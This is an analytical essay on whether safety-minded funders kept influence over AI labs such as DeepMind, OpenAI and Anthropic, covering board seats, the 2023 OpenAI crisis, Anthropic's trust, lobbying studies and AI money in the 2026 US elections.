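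In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was only a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received, while Google DeepMind received a C. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole still failed on existential threats in the summer of 2026. This matters because a race is only as safe as the lab that wins it, and a lab can be much more careful than Meta and still not careful enough to control a superintelligence.

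The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so it favours a lab that writes long policies and risk reports. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, also owns shares in Anthropic, which is a possible conflict of interest, though he does not award the grades. Still, Anthropic has come first repeatedly, which supports the view that it is more careful than its main rivals.

The ratings give less support to the claim that a safety-minded lab raises its rivals' standards. A lab could come first because every lab improved and it improved most, or because the others got worse. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Rivals copied Anthropic's scaling policy when it was new, but their commitments, like Anthropic's, have proved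 easy to weaken.

### A world without Anthropic

In 2026 Alexander replied to one of the labs' harshest critics, who had blamed effective altruists for supplying early money and talent to two leading AI companies. He thought that if such critics had got their way, Anthropic would never have existed and nobody who cared about safety would have joined a lab. In his view, the race would now be between xAI (Musk's AI company), Meta and OpenAI, and their alignment teams would do little more than stop chatbots from saying rude things.

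Alexander listed what the world would have lost. The head of the leading lab would not be writing to politicians to "jolt" them awake. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, would not have a large share of the world's computing power for that work. And Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start Safe Superintelligence, would not have $50 billion for what Alexander believed was a secret alignment project.

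Alexander thought the world would have gained a couple of pointless years in return. He cares about how much time people have between recognizing the danger and facing it, and he argued that slower AI progress would have delayed both by the same amount.

One critic replied that this was a caricature. The critics wanted governments to be able to control the pace of AI and stop it for many years if necessary, rather than for a short pause that would already be over. Preparing for such control takes a long time. By this critic's count, more than 200 people who worried about AI had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from the inside, when they could have been drafting treaties, briefing members of Congress and explaining the danger to the public.

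This comparison is better than Alexander's because it accounts for what else those people could have done. It may overestimate how useful they would have been as diplomats, and Alexander doubted that any government had ever managed to ban something so valuable and so far advanced.

Others disputed the benefits on his list. One wrote that Safe Superintelligence had published nothing about how it planned to advance alignment, and that no well-known safety researcher seemed to have joined it. Alexander admitted he had no special knowledge of the company. Another critic, who thought both sides had got a lot wrong, estimated that Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, which would make him much less worried than many of his company's supporters. Alexander largely agreed, but still thought that having someone like Amodei in charge of a frontier lab was better than he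 had expected.

The list of rivals also omits Google DeepMind, which is older than Anthropic and has its own safety researchers. It would probably have been among the leaders if Anthropic had never existed and all else had been the same.

Alexander's argument about the lost years applies to some labs more than others. For many politicians and members of the public, the awakening began with ChatGPT in November 2022. Anything that sped up AI before then brought both the awakening and the danger forward, and may have shortened the time between them only a little. But Anthropic released its first model after ChatGPT, so most of its competitive pressure has come during the period that Alexander wants to protect. If that period would have lasted six years and Anthropic has made progress 10% faster, it has shortened the period by about half a year. Its research, example and warnings would have to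 make the remaining time at least 10% more productive to make up for the loss.

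## Whether funders kept influence inside the labs

Influence over a lab matters most when the lab makes its most dangerous decisions, and those were still years away when the funders backed DeepMind in 2011 and OpenAI in 2017. The funders' formal rights at both labs, including their board seats, ended within about four years, before those decisions came.

### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind's early investors had two board seats and a large block of shares, but its founders controlled the board. When Google offered to buy the company, the founders wanted to sell. Musk and Luke Nosek, the director from Founders Fund, tried to raise money to stop the deal. According to Isaacson, they spent an hour on Skype arguing to Demis Hassabis that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold anyway, for a reported $650 million, and the investors were paid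 for their shares but lost their board seats.

According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders negotiated two safety conditions. Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board would oversee any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). The board met once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk was a member. Isaacson's biography of him says he came away thinking the board was worthless, and by that December he had co-founded OpenAI.

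DeepMind's founders then spent several years trying to regain some independence. They wanted a legal structure closer to a charity's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since it had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Google adopted a company-wide pledge against AI weapons in 2018 but dropped it in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-signed.

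None of the early investors could do anything about this, because the conditions were between Google and people who now worked for Google. Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011 and still has great respect for him, but he told Manifold in 2026 he was sure that a lot of Hassabis's effort goes into navigating Google's internal politics.

### Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board

Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. The clearest safety document from that period is OpenAI's charter of April 2018, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any careful rival that came close to building general AI first. Karnofsky shared responsibility for safety and governance at the time, so he may well have influenced the charter, but no public evidence shows how much.

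Someone on the funder's side who had talked to Karnofsky later described his work in modest terms, saying he had made room to discuss concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The same person pointed out that it is hard to prove what any one director changed.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board because of a conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded its competitor Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grant announcement had named him as a director but mentioned no right to choose his successor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year, and some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also worried about AI risk, had been a director since 2018. Open Philanthropy now had sympathisers on the board but no representative, and it could not tell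 them how to vote or replace them if they left.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three directors left OpenAI's nine-member board in the first half of 2023, and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were Altman, Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Dismissing the chief executive now took four votes instead of five.

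On 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces what followed day by day. Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit. By the next day, under pressure from investors and staff, the board reportedly wanted both men back. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire them to run a new AI laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. Microsoft had promised all of the employees jobs. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

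The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft made that right nearly useless. Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if the board had held out, most of the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models would have continued the same work at Microsoft, a richer company in which no nonprofit had any say.

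Money probably strengthened the staff's loyalty, since OpenAI was arranging a deal that would have let employees sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had also explained themselves badly, and many who signed the letter calling them incompetent may have believed it.

On 18 November a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum still thought the 2017 grant had been a good bet, but worried that Altman would either start a less careful lab or return and remove the safety-minded directors, which happened within four days.

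*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, so safety may not have been the reason. If it wasn't, the crisis is weaker evidence about whether a safety-minded board can restrain a lab than people on both sides tend to assume.

However, directors who meet a few times a year depend on managers for most of what they know, so they can hardly oversee safety if they cannot trust the chief executive. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered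 "no" when lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the work. This was the kind of commitment a safety-minded funder would hope for, and one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the 2017 grant had already proved worthwhile.

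Another reader pointed out that the pledge covered only computing power secured so far. It was therefore never going to amount to a fifth of OpenAI's effort. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold each year. If OpenAI's total supply grew as fast, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be under 5% of the 2024 supply, about 1% of the 2025 supply and 0.06% of the 2027 supply. That would still have been a great deal of computing power for safety research in 2023, when few groups outside the labs could afford any.

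People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept even this smaller promise. They said the team had never received anything near 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, complaining that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

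The announcement had set no yearly amounts and put nobody outside the company in charge of checking that the promise was kept. Karnofsky's old role on the board, overseeing safety work, would have suited that job well. But by the time the promise failed, he had been off the board for three years, and Toner and McCauley for six months.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit as a minority shareholder that mostly gave away money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, would not accept it. In October 2025 they allowed a version in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. The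 company's charter puts the mission ahead of profit on questions of safety and security.

The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model that OpenAI's own rules would allow. OpenAI must give the states 21 days' notice of any change that would weaken their oversight, and its senior staff must meet state officials four times a year. Open Philanthropy's published 2017 terms contained nothing nearly as strong.

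The states had this power because OpenAI had begun as a charity. A charity's assets have to serve its purpose, so the company needed the attorneys general not to object. Donors had much less to rely on. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, described his donations in court as "essentially free funding". He sought $134 billion in damages and a return to nonprofit status (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*), but lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

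It is unclear whether the foundation will use its new powers. When the restructuring took effect, the safety committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to block a release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals, but that directors serving on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

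Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, is more sceptical. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had chosen the current board and that it was no more constrained than the 2023 directors had been. He expects the board to behave sensibly for now but thinks people should judge such arrangements over decades, when different directors will be in charge.

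In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophe at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. OpenAI appointed him for his expertise, with no grant attached, and the attorneys general had by then given the committee duties.

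### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to settle who would control the company before any crisis arose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Their share of the board grew in stages, and they now control four of the seven seats. The trustees choose directors and the directors supervise the managers, so the trust is two steps away from any decision about a model. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

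Existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and the trustees' backgrounds have changed. Christiano was one of the first five and left in 2024. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance, not for AI safety. These trustees might be good at spotting a dishonest chief executive, but they would need help to judge whether a model is safe.

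The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and five months later the trust had not filled the seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that this left three directors who owed their seats to the trust and three who owed theirs to shareholders, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but on most other questions the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest.

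Stockholders have had the power to change the trust from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped to design it, describes a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers. The required majority rises over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent and that the published descriptions are hard to interpret. Fried, speaking before Anthropic went public, saw the failsafe as the design's main strength, because trustees whom investors can remove will be careful not to go too far, which makes investors less likely to remove them.

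The co-founders' special share now gives them a majority in most shareholder votes, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, an alliance of executives and staff like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 would have legal power at Anthropic. The trustees would probably lose a similar fight, and because they would know that in advance, they are less likely to start one.

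The founders' control can end, because their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so although the trust looks weak in 2026, it could be the main power at Anthropic in 2040. That offers little reassurance to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

### Anthropic's funders

Start-ups usually give their big investors more influence than Anthropic gave its early ones. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in venture-backed companies commonly get board seats, which let them help hire and fire senior managers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round without becoming a director. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had wanted on the board, was a director until May 2024, when he stepped down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. The trust had just appointed Jay Kreps,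 a software executive, who resigned two years later.

FTX, the largest investor in Anthropic's second round, got no votes. It collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. The people winding up the exchange took over its stake of roughly 8% and sold it in 2024, most of it for a reported $884 million, a figure that also appears in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic lost little from the collapse because it had never given FTX any control. This gives founders a good reason to offer the next rich supporter non-voting shares too, however sincere that supporter may be.

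Tallinn's position has weakened more gradually. In April 2026 Steve Hsu said on Manifold that he believed Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat on Anthropic's board, and Tallinn did not correct him. An observer can normally attend meetings but not vote. Hsu asked whether Tallinn had helped persuade Anthropic to delay Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and Tallinn replied, "Not directly". He said the company's growth had left each stakeholder with "less and less voice" and made it move so fast that somebody who did not live nearby could hardly follow what was happening.

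He was still glad about the delay, because it went against Anthropic's commercial incentives. His investment may have worked through his choice of founders rather than through "voice", since he backed people who were already cautious and years later they chose the delay without asking him. For an early investor, choosing the founders may matter more than any later conversation with them. But he deserves credit for their caution only if they would have struggled to raise money without him, and he thinks they would not have.

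### Dilution, capital and staff

A funder loses influence over a lab as it grows, even if the two never quarrel. Suppose an investor buys 10% of a lab and doesn't invest in the next five funding rounds, each of which gives new investors 15% of the company. The original stake shrinks to 10% × 0.85⁵, or about 4.4%. If the founders then take 50.1% of the votes, the investor is left with about 2.2% of them. A grantmaker in Open Philanthropy's position has no shares to dilute, but its grant becomes a smaller part of what the lab needs.

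The new capital also comes from companies with other aims. Nolan (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. The full amount would be more than 300 times the entire round that Tallinn led. Most of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but a lab expecting $30 billion has to consider what might stop the money from coming.

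Staff also become more powerful over time. In 2017 OpenAI's board could in principle have hired a new team, because the company had no product and lived on donations. By 2023 the company's value lay mostly in about 700 people who could all leave together. Altman had recruited many of them and saw them every day, while most had probably never met Toner or McCauley. A funder who wanted lasting influence would have needed friends among the researchers as well as a board vote.

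A director who disagrees with a chief executive can argue, ask for information, vote against a budget, or try to dismiss him. The first three have little force if most directors are content, and dismissal is so drastic that a board can seldom attempt it twice. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, think attempting it can make things worse than doing nothing. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. Gioino recounts how those directors refused in 2021 to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. After boycotts and a fall in its share price, Unilever gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

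Fried says that the OpenAI directors who thought Altman could not lead a safe company ended up off the board, with Altman in charge. That is a fair account of the outcome, but two failures cannot show that every drastic step would end the same way. The result might have been different if the directors had prepared better, for example by agreeing on a lasting successor beforehand or giving staff a full explanation on the first day.

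### Research on shareholder pressure

Economists have studied many more attempts to influence companies than there have been in AI. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the private records of a large asset manager that pressed American companies to change their environmental, social and governance practices. The records cover 2,152 attempts at 613 listed companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, usually after two or three approaches and a year and a half of work. Investors did better on environmental and social questions when they worked together, and companies that cared about their reputation were more likely to agree.

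An 18% success rate is encouraging for a funder with several modest requests, because five independent requests would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.82⁵). Frontier labs also care about their reputations, especially among the researchers they hope to hire.

But the requests in the study cost companies little or even paid off. In the year after a successful engagement, the company's shares did about 7 percentage points better than expected, while after a failed one they did as expected. Publishing a risk report costs an AI lab very little, but a lab that holds back its best model for six months may lose customers and staff to rivals. The chance of persuading a lab to do that is therefore probably well below 18%.

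Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare persuasion with selling in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), which is a mathematical model, not a study of real companies. Each investor in it gives some weight to the effects of a decision on other people. In simplified form, an investor who can decide the vote supports a change if:

> weight on others × (harm avoided − cost to the company) > investor's share × cost to the company

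Suppose a precaution costs a company $100 million and prevents $150 million of harm. A shareholder who owns 0.001% of the company loses $1,000 by voting for it, and should do so if they value a dollar to other people at more than 0.002 cents. An investor who owns 2% loses $2 million, and would have to value a dollar to other people at 4 cents or more.

If most investors care even slightly about others, voting leads a company to do what is best for society, but selling their shares does not, because less scrupulous investors buy them once the price drops a little. When most investors are selfish, voting fails and selling does more good, though usually still not enough.

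In the model, Tallinn's hope of displacing investors who don't care about safety can work only if enough like-minded people buy voting shares. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold the majority of votes. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. If a delay cost shareholders $10 billion, each founder would lose about $140 million, but only $28 million after giving away 80% of the shares as promised. In the model, that pledge makes the founders more willing to pay for safety than owners who keep everything. An outside investor can add little, because the founders' majority lets them approve or block a precaution regardless of the investor's vote.

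### Influence that leaves no record

Most of what is publicly known about influence in these labs comes from disputes. When a director's question leads the chief executive to quietly change a plan, no resignation or lawsuit brings it to light. A history based on lawsuits and leaks will therefore understate how useful board seats are.

Karnofsky or the directors who came after him may have influenced some of OpenAI's practices. The company had an alignment team, a charter that put safety above winning, and an internal board that reviewed new models before release. The charter's promise to help a careful rival survived the 2025 restructuring. Even Murati's testimony about the skipped review can support the defence, because the use of a false excuse to avoid the review suggests that it mattered.

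However, people other than the funders wanted the same things. Dario Amodei and Christiano were working on safety at OpenAI before the grant, and Google DeepMind set up safety teams after its investors had lost their seats. An outsider would need board minutes or accounts from people who were there to credit Karnofsky with a policy. Musk's lawsuit revealed a good deal of private evidence, but the lawyers were looking for broken promises and had little reason to ask about advice that OpenAI had followed.

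In an early 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, but he did not think it was the only consideration. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also distinguished support for OpenAI from this particular grant, much of which was about taking part in early decisions, but he did not say which decisions had changed.

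His overall verdict on the grant is unclear. In the transcript quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that he doesn't look back on it as one of the better ones, "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was about average or, if the transcript's "don't" is a slip, that it was one of the better ones. One reader took him to be very uncertain.

He was speaking ten months before the board crisis, so his account doesn't cover it, and he had a conflict of interest because his wife was by then president of a competitor. His account is still more favourable than many critics would expect from someone in that position.

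Another defender of the grant, writing after the crisis, thought that $30 million had been a reasonable price for a board seat at what became the leading lab, and that the mistake was losing the seat. By this writer's count, people worried about AI safety made up about half of OpenAI's board at the beginning of 2023 and none of it a year later. The writer found hardly any discussion of how they might have kept their seats.

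This criticism is stronger than it may seem, because some of the losses were avoidable. In 2017, Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successor, or for a written rule that the board would always have a director responsible for safety. Altman might have refused, since he had treated the grant as welcome but optional. But start-ups often give board seats to major early backers, and OpenAI had far less reason to resist in 2017, when Open Philanthropy was about to pay for a third of its budget, than at any time afterwards.

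## Whether ties to labs bring influence over governments

In 2017 Open Philanthropy hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would also bring it into discussions of government policy. Even after its board seat ends, a funder on good terms with a lab may still get introductions to the ministers and legislators who consult the lab. But a meeting matters only if the official then decides something differently and that decision survives the next election.

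Nobody has measured how often people with ties to AI labs get such meetings, or what comes of them. The closest evidence is about campaign donors and lobbyists in the United States.

### Donors, lobbyists and experts

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used the requests as an experiment. About a dozen CREDO members in each district, all past campaign donors, had agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar offices and randomly picked one in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The others received the same email, except that it called the visitors "local constituents".

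| Most senior person the visitors met | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting but a large effect on who attended. The counts are small (12.5% is eight offices and 2.4% is three), but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

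The emails never claimed that the visitors had given money to that particular member. The visitors benefited from a general reputation as donors, and a funder known as a friend of OpenAI might benefit similarly. The comparison is imperfect because a donor may give to the legislator in the future, while a lab's friend may have only an opinion to offer.

Kalla and Broockman could not show that the meetings changed any decisions. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of them had never answered the emails. If a lab's introduction works as well as the word "donors" did, it adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a senior meeting. If one senior meeting in 20 then changes a decision, a funder would have to make about 200 requests to change one decision.

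Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). City staff are legally required to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress choose whom to meet, so donors could still have an advantage in Congress. An introduction probably helps most with officials who control their own schedules.

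Connections can also end suddenly. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, their revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed down, and the loss was larger if the senator had held powerful committee posts. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the sudden drop had to come from the lost connection.

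Revenue shows what clients will pay for a connection but doesn't measure what the connection achieves. Still, these lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their business, presumably because they had other contacts and knew their subject. A funder who gets access through a lab has less to fall back on, because that access depends on the funder's contact at the lab and the lab's contact in government, and either person can leave.

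In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to separate the value of lobbyists' contacts from that of their knowledge. They used federal lobbying records and treated campaign donations from a lobbyist to a politician as a sign of a connection. When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to follow, whereas pure experts would have kept to their subject. For example, a lobbyist whose contact moved from a health committee to a defence committee might start lobbying on defence. The researchers also identified a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposing party listened to. Clients paid extra for both connections and expertise, but the researchers found the premium for connections more consistent.

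A frontier lab has both political contacts and knowledge of new models that officials struggle to find elsewhere. A funder can use the lab's contacts more easily than its knowledge, but an election can remove those contacts from power. A philanthropist who wants to be heard by both parties may do better to employ experts, which does not require funding a lab.

### The agreements of 2023

A warning about an industry is harder to dismiss when the people who run it have signed it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Three chief executives of AI labs, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other scientists. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had met the three executives six days earlier, and he responded that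 his government was looking at the statement very carefully.

Funders helped produce the statement, but mainly by funding the nonprofit, which had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. The lab leaders needed little persuading. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed the danger in his 2008 doctoral thesis. The early investors may still deserve some credit for helping people with these views become heads of leading labs. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, did not sign.

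Two months later, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to let outsiders take part in the testing, and to protect their models from theft. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no safety-minded philanthropist backing them, so a company did not need one to accept these terms. The government already had enough reason to ask for commitments because of ChatGPT, and promises without penalties suited the companies better than a law.

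Anthropic's part in the talks is a better argument for funding it. In May 2023 it was still a small company, yet Vice President Kamala Harris invited Amodei to the White House with the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's investors had helped a cautious company gain access to the government, but they did not attend the meeting themselves.

The American results did not last long. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

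Britain's agreements proved more durable. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give a government taskforce early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The labs were slow to provide this access, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet let the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, the British institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

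People with lab ties were closer to this agreement than to the other two. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak put in charge of the taskforce, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic. But he got the job two months after the Financial Times published his essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI", and the essay may well have done more than his stake to get him appointed. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, and then at OpenAI.

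Leung's career is close to what the funders hoped for in 2017, since she learned how a lab works and took that knowledge into government. But it does not show that the OpenAI grant was necessary, because OpenAI would probably have hired her anyway, and supporting a research group costs far less than supporting a lab.

Sunak lost office in July 2024, but the institute already had a budget and a technical staff, and it continued under the next government. He became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

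### State laws in California and New York

A company gives up little by making a voluntary promise, so its position on binding laws is a harder test. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. A sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

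| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Asked for changes, then said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs | Opposed | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Endorsed | Did not endorse; wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Voiced concerns about the first version, then supported the final one | Supported the final version | Law after amendments, December 2025 |

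OpenAI opposed SB 1047 despite its earlier grant from Open Philanthropy, whose allies had left OpenAI's board by then. OpenAI argued that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter supporting the bill, so support within a company could come from staff rather than management.

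Anthropic's record is somewhat more favourable to its early investors. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to remove the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred, and he accepted much of what it wanted. Amodei then cautiously endorsed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A funder who wanted the state to intervene before a catastrophe would have seen Anthropic help to weaken the bill and then fail to save it. Someone who thought the original version had no chance of becoming law could credit Anthropic with a reasonable attempt at compromise.

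SB 53, also by Wiener, was less demanding than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic's endorsement in September 2025 gave Newsom evidence that a frontier lab could accept the law. But he had already asked a group of experts for proposals after vetoing SB 1047, and he might have signed SB 53 without the endorsement. Anthropic may have contributed more through its own scaling policy, which was an early model for the kind of plan the law requires.

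New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained at the time that it was too broad, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it. Both laws, as enacted, were therefore acceptable to leading labs. That is a benefit if the alternative was no law, but it also means the labs helped limit how strict the laws could be.

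### Money in the 2026 elections

The next dispute was about whether states should regulate AI at all. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws. Super PACs may spend without limit on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign to block state laws and punish the lawmakers who push them.

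The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. That is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's grant contributed little to Brockman's fortune, and OpenAI is not the donor, but a funder who hoped the lab's leaders would press for careful regulation would have been badly disappointed.

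Anthropic funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards, and Gage puts its total at $40 million by the election. American law bars charitable foundations from spending on candidates, so the company could do something that many philanthropists could not. But rich individuals can give directly to super PACs without going through a lab.

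By June, Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, were describing the midterm races as a contest between rival camps in the AI industry. The largest fight came that month in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted regulation.

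In November Democrats won control of Congress. The candidates of the AI networks fared as follows, according to Gage:

| Network | Main backers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost all three of its competitive general-election races |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

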